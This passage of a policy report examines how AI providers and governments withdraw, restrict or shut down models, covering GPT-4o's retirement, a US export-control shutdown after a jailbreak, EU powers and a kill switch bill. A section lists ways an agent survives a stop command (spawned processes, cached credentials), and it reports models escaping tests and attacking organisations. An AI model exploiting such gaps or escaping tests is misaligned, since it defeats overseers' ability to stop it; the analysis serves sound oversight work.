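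On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That percentage probably understates the model's popularity because it seems to count all ChatGPT users, but OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) points out.

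Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and accused OpenAI of breaking its promises about how long the model would last and how much notice it would give.

Most of what users had built around GPT-4o carried on with other models. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that old conversations and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up for a particular task) now continue with a newer model. Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom GPTs until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement. On 11 March, OpenAI also retired from ChatGPT one of the replacements, GPT-5.1, which it had shaped partly in response to users who liked GPT-4o.

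GPT-4o also remained available through the API, so anyone with an API key and a little technical skill could have kept talking to it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who were trying to recreate the model instead.

GPT-4o's withdrawal is better evidence than Tay or Galactica for O'Brien and colleagues' worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model that people depend on. User protests forced OpenAI to restore GPT-4o within a day, and the company waited six months before trying again. However, OpenAI was withdrawing the model to simplify its product range and did not claim that it was dangerous, so it might have resisted the protests if it had been acting for safety reasons. Users liked GPT-4o's warmth, and the April update had taken a similar quality to a harmful extreme, so the trait that worries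 a developer may be the one that users defend most strongly.

### Grok's image tools

In January 2026 Elon Musk's xAI restricted the image tools of its chatbot, Grok, twice in a week without withdrawing the model. Users of his social network, X, had been asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and some had asked for sexualised images of children. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, reports that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. Holyrood's *X limits Grok AI image generation feature to paid users* reports that Ofcom, the British media regulator, had urgently contacted X and xAI to ask how they were complying with their legal duties.

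On 9 January, Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to create or edit images. Critics reasonably called this "insulting" and "not effective". Subscribers could still make the images, and the separate Grok app still let people generate pictures for free, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The paywall probably reduced the number of images on X, and it gave xAI payment details for the people making them. But it only restricted who could use Grok, so it didn't fix the problem that Grok would make sexualized images.

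X announced stronger measures on 14 January. By then California's attorney general had opened an investigation, and several countries had blocked Grok or begun their own investigations, according to LexisNexis' *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers, DW reported. It also began blocking users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal.

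The ban on edits dealt with the harmful use directly, but it relies on software to recognise real people and revealing clothes, which will sometimes make mistakes. Switching off image editing entirely would have been more reliable, but it would also have blocked every harmless edit. The location block has a bigger gap because it depends on where the user is. Someone in a country without such a law could still generate an image of a woman who lives in a country that has one.

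xAI could presumably have imposed the same restrictions on 9 January, or before the first complaint. The technology is unlikely to have changed much in those five days, but the pressure from governments had grown.

### Stated and tested abilities

Few companies have explained how quickly they could stop or replace a model in an emergency. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, surveyed developers about this. OpenAI answered that it can "rapidly roll back model deployments globally" and restrict functions such as a model's use of tools. It also said it has incident plans and staff on call. It cited the GPT-4o rollback as evidence.

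OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o is good evidence that the company can replace a recent version of a model with an older one in about a day. OpenAI did not have to stop GPT-4o altogether, do so within an hour, or cut off its own researchers, so the rollback is not evidence that it could do any of these.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Institute that it could return a model to a previous version worldwide within 12 hours. It said that in the previous year it had tested a full rollback and the restriction of particular capabilities, in both cases including models used internally, and had held at least one live emergency drill. Its emergency plan names an incident commander and provides for a team on duty around the clock. The Institute's summary of incident response at eight companies lists a drill only for Z.ai.

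Z.ai's answers are self-reported, and an outsider would learn more from a report of what went wrong in the drill. But a company that has run a drill is in a much better position than one that has only written a plan. Harrow's managers could have told the Institute in good faith in June that they could stop their model at any time, because nobody had noticed that the command was broken.

### Promises to stop

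A company that can stop a model may still choose not to. Most large developers publish a *safety framework*, a policy for managing catastrophic risks, and these policies contain some commitments to pause. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who would make the final decision. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so each could continue because the others had. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%.

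More recent documents are vague in the same way. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and other public material, to describe a typical company that uses AI agents in its own research. Such a company has some ability to pause, restrict or reroute a model "if confidence in the primary system drops sufficiently". It might switch to a weaker model that it trusts more, or have people do the work.

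No one outside the company can check a threshold worded as "sufficiently". Carlucci and colleagues also found no named person or team with the authority to pause a model, though they did find a named executive who may approve a temporary internal release before a full audit. The researchers acknowledge that the companies may have assigned the authority to pause without publishing it, but if staff have to find out who holds it during an emergency, pausing the model will take longer.

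Google DeepMind's framework also covers a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. In the passage the Future of Life Institute quotes, the company says it aims to share information with the authorities where this would help with safety. This is a weak commitment to notify the government, and it does not require the company to stop the model.

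### How a stop command can fail

Carlucci and colleagues also examined what happens when someone does give the order. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method. For each command in a system, the analyst asks what would happen if nobody gave it, if someone gave it unnecessarily, if it came too early or too late, or if it ended too soon, then looks for possible causes of each. The researchers used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios for a coding agent, then checked them and grouped them into a few dozen types. They have not confirmed that these possible failures occur in practice.

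The agent, or something it started, can survive a shutdown command. It may have launched other programs that keep running after it stops. If staff remove its permissions instead, a *cached credential*, a digital pass issued to the agent before the change, may still work. The company's infrastructure may have moved the agent to a different machine without the engineer knowing. Some shutdown commands let a program finish what it is doing before it exits, so a program that never responds can delay the shutdown indefinitely.

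In other scenarios, the command works but causes damage. If the command interrupts an agent after it has deleted old records but before it has written the new ones, the company loses both. If the agent has locked a shared file, the file stays locked. A false alarm does lasting harm if staff become slower to give or obey the next command.

A command may also work but come too late, because a manager took hours to approve it or the warning was stuck in a queue. Better engineering can deal with leftover programs and old credentials, but delays in approval are harder to fix because they come from how the company makes decisions. A test that begins when an engineer issues the command would not detect these delays.

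### Copies the provider cannot reach

A provider can withdraw a model only from servers that it controls or whose owner will cooperate. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models through their own clouds. Requests for these models pass through the cloud company's systems and may never reach the developer's gateway. Whether the developer can cut off access itself depends on its contract with the cloud company and on who operates the servers. If it has to ask the cloud company, the speed of the withdrawal depends partly on how quickly that company responds, so the two would need to agree on a procedure in advance.

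The developer loses all control over a copy that runs inside a customer's closed network. A legal dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon) has produced unusually detailed evidence about this. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February and early March 2026, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and designated the company a *supply chain risk*, meaning a supplier that might sabotage the systems it sells to. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic could disrupt military operations by turning Claude off or sending harmful updates.

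Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, wrote in a sworn declaration that "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'", as quoted in AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). He said that Claude runs on an *air-gapped* system, one with no connection to outside networks, which a contractor manages. AIChief's *Pentagon, Anthropic nearly aligned, court filing reveals* reports that once Claude is on that system, Anthropic has no access to it and cannot push unauthorised updates. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company took the same position before a federal appeals court in April and added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

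At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic was unable to alter Claude on government systems. He conceded that the government had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, though an audit was under way, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. In August the judge ruled mainly for Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to Claude once it is deployed in a national security system.

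According to the order, Anthropic controls little else there. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has software that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot intervene. Anthropic bans certain military uses by contract, but it has no technical means of enforcing the ban and cannot directly see how the military uses the model.

In September, the appeals court, considering a different law, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing certain functions. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United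 States Department of War* (2026).

The appeals court's majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, ETV Bharat reports, and the technical points in the two rulings are compatible. Anthropic cannot switch off a copy that the military already has, but it builds the next version. Any refusals Anthropic trains into a model are part of the weights and are copied with them. Anthropic can therefore influence a model before delivering it to a closed network, but afterwards only the Pentagon or its contractor can shut it down.

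A provider also has no control over stolen weights, and in that case it has no contractor to contact. If Harrow withdrew its model after a theft, the thief could be the only person still running it.

### Dependence and fallback models

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also shows how hard it can be for a customer to give up a model. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Department of War up to six months to phase it out. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep supplying his department during that time, even though the government was calling the company a danger to national security. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) reproduces both men's statements.

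Dependence matters because stopping a model can do more harm than leaving it on. Suppose 24 of the 12,000 answers that Harrow's model gives each day contain a wrong dose. If the clinics' doctors would make 60 such mistakes a day without the model, withdrawing it would injure more patients than it protected. But if Harrow has kept an older model ready that would make only 12, it could halve the errors by switching to that model as soon as it noticed the problem. Engineers call such a substitute a *fallback*.

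A fallback needs enough capacity to take over the work. If Anthropic withdrew Opus 5.5, a Start customer that had been using its full allowance could move only a quarter of that output to Fable 5.2, which has a lower limit. Many other customers would be moving at the same time, so Anthropic might not have enough machines ready to serve even those who stayed within their limits. A second provider would reduce this risk, but the customer would need to have an account there already.

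The substitute also has to be safe. Carlucci and colleagues warn that when a company upgrades a model overnight, its monitoring software is still set up for the old model and may miss new kinds of misbehaviour. The same could happen when a company switches models in a hurry to escape a fault. A customer that has already tested the substitute itself is less likely to switch to a model that causes new problems.

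Notice gives customers time for this work. ChatGPT users had 15 days to prepare for losing GPT-4o, while some business customers had 64. OpenAI also lets some organisations keep selected older models for a limited period while they adapt, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Providers can allow this time when they retire a model because the old model can safely keep running. In an emergency there is no time for notice, so customers must rely on what they have already prepared.

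A provider can also become dependent on its own model. Suppose its security team uses the model to watch for intruders. Shutting the model down would leave the company unprotected, so the team has a strong reason to keep it running even when the model itself is the suspected problem. Carlucci and colleagues propose prohibiting companies from deploying AI in ways that create technical or operational dependencies preventing a safe rollback or emergency shutdown at any time. If such a dependency developed anyway, the company would have to restore its ability to shut the model down before letting it continue any work that affects safety.

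The researchers propose this requirement for AI systems that companies use internally, and no law imposes it. It is hard to meet because dependence usually builds up gradually. A company's security team might start by using the model to summarise alerts, and a year later have nobody left who can read the raw logs. A yearly review might miss this change, but a one-day drill without the model would probably reveal it.

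If a company discovers the dependency only when it needs to stop the model, Carlucci and colleagues recommend cruder methods, such as cutting the model off from the network, revoking its credentials or terminating the machines it runs on. Harrow's engineers could have used these methods when their command failed in July. That would have stopped the wrong doses, but unless the clinics had another way to calculate doses, their doctors would have had to rely on memory.

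## Shutdown orders under existing law

A *shutdown order* is a government's instruction to a provider to stop or restrict a particular model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic such an order for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both models went offline worldwide that evening. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

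The department used export-control law, which Congress wrote to prevent foreign access to sensitive goods and technology. Many of the episode's oddities resulted from using that law.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week, and its researchers found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did so the same day. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to people familiar with Amazon. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies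 called officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning.

Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 pm Eastern that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic kept them running.

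Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 pm. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

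The letter did not restrict American users, but it took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 pm. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that its other models kept running.

The shutdown took a little over four and a half hours from the letter's arrival. It also seems to have covered Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, because Anthropic later promised to re-enable Fable 5 there. Most of the delay came before the letter, which arrived roughly a day after Jassy's call, so a faster shutdown mechanism could have saved only the last few hours.

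Anthropic could easily cut off a named customer by closing its account, but it could not cut off foreign nationals as a group, because nationality belongs to each person behind an account. A few weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to end one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly.

### Two accounts of the cause

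David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side the next day. He claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, that the company refused, and that the order was a reluctant last resort. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness".

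Anthropic described a much more limited technique, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said this turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. When Anthropic tested weaker models later that month, several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

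The public evidence on how serious the jailbreak was favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites New York Times reporting that some of the officials involved later thought the report was misleading.

The government may have had evidence it could not publish. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But according to Anthropic, researchers from that centre have tested both the original and the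 new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong.

The two sides disagree less about the refusal. According to its own source, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor, and it kept selling Fable 5 until the letter came. But Anthropic had little choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it. It announced a fix on 30 June, 18 days later, and could hardly have built one in 90 minutes.

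Some officials may also have had concerns that no fix would have resolved. One told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration, so that the government could harden its own defences first. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. Others suspected that the order came from a grudge, because the Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic for months over the military's use of Claude. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it was hard to tell whether the order was motivated by safety or dislike of the company.

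Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 because of similar capabilities, which is some evidence that the government had not acted out of a grudge. OpenAI agreed, so the government did not need to issue an order.

### The terms of the return

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Lutnick first eased the restrictions in a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's own foreign employees, and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed restricted although it had the stronger safeguards, presumably because anyone could buy it.

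Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on general sale the next day with a new safety classifier. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming.

According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised government testers early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with computing power and help from its staff. It also promised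 to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks.

The department can reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The first condition is so broad that almost any change could meet it. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The exact terms of Anthropic's commitments remain secret.

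This makes it harder for a provider to refuse a formally voluntary request. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order that invites developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release and disclaims any mandatory licensing. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not accept. After the events of June, providers will probably treat the invitation as mandatory.

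### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

Under American export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Kessler heads, decides which items need a licence before they leave the country, usually through published rules. To act faster, it can send an *"is informed" letter*, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public consultation. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

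The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler told the committee that BIS does not need their formal approval to impose a licence requirement by letter. No department outside Commerce reviewed the June letter.

A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology, inside the United States, to someone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. The rules treat releasing it to a German engineer in Boston, for example, as an export to Germany. This is how an export control came to apply to Anthropic's own offices.

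*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick relied on. One authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks this risk had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but it knows of no precedent for responding by requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world.

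### Whether remote use is an export

A person who uses Fable 5 sends text to a server and gets text back, but the model's weights never leave the provider's machines. The main legal dispute is whether Anthropic has exported anything in that exchange. Under the existing rules, it probably has not.

BIS itself long took this view of cloud software. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised that remote use is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown found those opinions still posted on the BIS website. The deemed-export rule applies only to a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

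Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though a skilled person can, with effort, work back from it to the source code that programmers wrote. Members of Congress also seem to doubt that current law covers remote use, since in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to it.

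The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation. If a foreign company can copy a model's abilities from its answers, access to the model may eventually give away part of the technology. This argument is weakened by the fact that the rules exempt object code despite a similar risk.

The government could also argue that Fable 5's answers are themselves technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify if the tools for the attack are controlled items. Rozenshtein considers this arguable, but it would justify blocking only dangerous answers, and Lutnick's letter blocked all answers, including help with a spreadsheet. Rozenshtein thinks the department could defend the full block only by showing that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones,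 which Anthropic disputes.

Export law fits the weights much better, since they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on the weights alone would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic might have needed some of those employees to repair the safeguards.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. The order had lasted 18 days, and an order that short can have its intended effect before a judge has time to rule on it.

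### Why the order covered only foreigners

The government seems to have wanted Americans to lose access to Fable 5 too. In the 1 pm call, it told Anthropic to take both models down altogether. Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues that the order covered only foreigners because export controls were the strongest tool immediately available. Export controls can restrict foreigners' access to American technology, but they offer no obvious way to stop an American from using an American model at home.

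He finds the alternatives a poor fit. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and it exempts "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct what companies produce, but using it to stop a product would be difficult. No agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can recall some medical products.

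If Christakis is right, the order removed the models from the market only because Anthropic could not comply with it more narrowly. If Anthropic had already checked every user's passport, it could have complied fully while cutting off a French hospital's security team and continuing to serve American criminals. As providers introduce identity checks, an order of this kind will disrupt fewer people, but it will also be less useful against a model that is dangerous no matter who uses it.

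The order still alarmed American allies, some of whom had been using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* contrasts the order with a presidential memorandum issued a week earlier. The memorandum directed American security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system their personnel depend on, but allied governments had no such assurance about Mythos.

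### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act covers *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of work and include the models behind Claude and ChatGPT. Article 93 lets the European Commission, where necessary and appropriate, ask a provider to restrict such a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

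The usual procedure gives a provider far more protection than Anthropic had in June. The European Commission can first evaluate the model, with access that may include the weights, and may hold talks with the provider before requesting anything. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to send the provider its preliminary findings before imposing a fine and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider can also ask to see the evidence in the file.

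The regulation also provides an emergency procedure, the nearest European equivalent to Lutnick's letter. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest under the Act, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. The regulation sets no minimum notice for such an order.

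A jailbreak alone would probably not be enough to justify an order. The Commission would have to connect it to a breach, such as a failure to reduce a serious risk that the provider was supposed to assess. The order would apply only to the EU market, so a provider could comply by blocking users there, which is much easier than sorting users by nationality.

So far the Commission has mainly asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic later reported that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to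 open formal proceedings in December or January.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers a model still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If proceedings opened in January, they would come about six months after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas Lutnick's letter came a day after Jassy's call. The slower process gives a provider time to correct factual mistakes, but it would do little to stop an attack in progress unless the Commission used its emergency power.

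### Italy's order against ChatGPT

A European regulator stopped a chatbot before the AI Act became law. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which allows national authorities to limit or ban the use of personal data.

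The Garante saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. It also objected that OpenAI did not properly tell people about the collection, that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about them, and that nothing kept out children under 13. Ten days earlier, a bug had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details.

The order did not mention switching off a model, but ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing what the user types. OpenAI blocked access from Italy but left the service running elsewhere. People in Italy could bypass the block with a VPN.

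In April the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI added clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and a question about users' ages. It restored the service on 28 April, after about four weeks.

Like the American order, the Garante's order took effect before the provider could contest it and ended when the provider agreed to changes. But the Garante published its reasons at the start and its conditions within two weeks, so OpenAI and the public knew what the company had to do.

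### Grounds for an order

| | US export controls | EU AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | For the June order, a claimed risk of use by foreign military intelligence and a claimed need to control emerging technology | A breach of the Act or a serious risk from the model; in an emergency, initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage | Unlawful use of personal data |
| Procedure | Private letter with immediate effect and no hearing | Evaluation and possible talks before a request; faster interim measures in an emergency | In Italy, an urgent public order, then published conditions for lifting it |
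| Remedy | No access for foreign nationals without a licence | Restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU | A limit or ban on using personal data |
| Use so far | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days | Requests for information from Anthropic and OpenAI | ChatGPT in Italy, for about four weeks |

A provider can read the AI Act or the GDPR and see roughly what could lead to an order, but American providers had no comparable guide. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria would determine when Fable 5 could return. One of the four, Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the following month.

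In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute set out a fair process based on technical facts. It warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because probably no company can yet make a model that nobody can jailbreak. Neither provision Lutnick cited mentions jailbreaks, so Anthropic could not have learned from them how secure Fable 5 had to be.

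## What a mandated shutdown capability would require

Six weeks after Lutnick's letter, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) gives two main reasons for the bill: nothing currently requires the developers of the most powerful models to keep a working way to intervene, and in June the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill would create a *mandated shutdown capability* (a standing duty to be able to stop a model) and a separate government power to order a company to stop one.

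The text Lieu filed in the U.S. House of Representatives gives both jobs to the secretary of homeland security. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would decide exactly which companies, models and incidents the bill covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

### Companies and models covered

The bill would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

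1. It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product that incorporates such a system.
2. It gives third parties access through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The first test uses the price of renting computers from an American cloud company, so a developer with its own cheap data centre gets no advantage. If an AI chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or 10,000 chips running continuously for about seven months. If the price halved, a developer could use twice as much computing before reaching the threshold.

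These figures could change, because CISA would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the models, how developers make the weights available, and the need to cover work that could advance AI in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

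The revenue test counts revenue "from such technology", which could mean one model or all of a company's large models together. If it means one model, a new model would be exempt until the year after it had earned $500 million. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so under that reading Anthropic would not have been required to be able to stop it when Lutnick's letter arrived. The sponsors are very unlikely to have wanted this, and CISA would probably count all of a company's large models together.

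Harrow would be exempt on either reading. It would have to charge each of its 300 client clinics about $1.7 million a year to reach $500 million.

Lieu's office describes the bill as covering developers, but the definition depends on who operates a model. A cloud company that sells access to Claude could be covered if it earned enough from those sales, which would help shut down copies that Anthropic cannot stop by itself. A company with a very successful app built on someone else's model could also be covered. A developer that only publishes its model's weights might not be, because other people run the copies, and a download isn't clearly "similar" to an API or a hosted service.

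### The four required abilities

CISA would have to write a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

1. Stop inference.
2. Terminate users' access.
3. Suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or the secretary identifies as a risk.
4. Shut the technology down.

The bill does not explain how the ability to stop inference differs from the ability to shut a model down. Presumably a company that stops inference can leave the model loaded and ready to resume, while a shutdown takes it off the servers.

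The bill sets no time limit for any of the four. Anthropic took just over four and a half hours to disable its two models in June, and OpenAI needed about a day to roll back GPT-4o. A company that needed a week could argue that it had the required capability, unless CISA's rule set a deadline.

Suspending a use pattern is the hardest ability to keep ready. A provider can close any account by its name or number, but it can recognise a pattern only after someone has described it. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was one such pattern, and Anthropic took more than two weeks after the shutdown to announce a classifier that blocked it. Until a provider has built a classifier for a pattern, it has to block something broader, such as all programming requests.

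The third ability also gives a government official a role in account bans. The secretary could identify an account as posing a risk of a serious incident, a violation of law, or merely a violation of the provider's terms of service. For example, Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, so the secretary could identify the account of a start-up that seemed likely to do so, even if it had not yet broken the rule.

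This clause requires the provider to be able to suspend the start-up, but does not clearly require it to do so unless the secretary also issues an emergency order, which needs stronger grounds. A provider might still suspend the start-up rather than argue with a department that can fine it, and the bill gives the start-up no right of appeal.

Read literally, the bill might require Anthropic to build a remote shutdown switch into the Pentagon's air-gapped copy of Claude, which would conflict with the June presidential memorandum against such switches. The bill makes no exception for national security systems, so CISA would probably have to create one.

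### Graduated measures

CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, to suit "the severity and immediacy" of a risk. The bill's graduated deployment-corrections framework lists these measures:

- throttling, which means slowing the model's answers, limiting users' access or reducing the computing power available to it
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending it
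- shutting it down
- moving any operation that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

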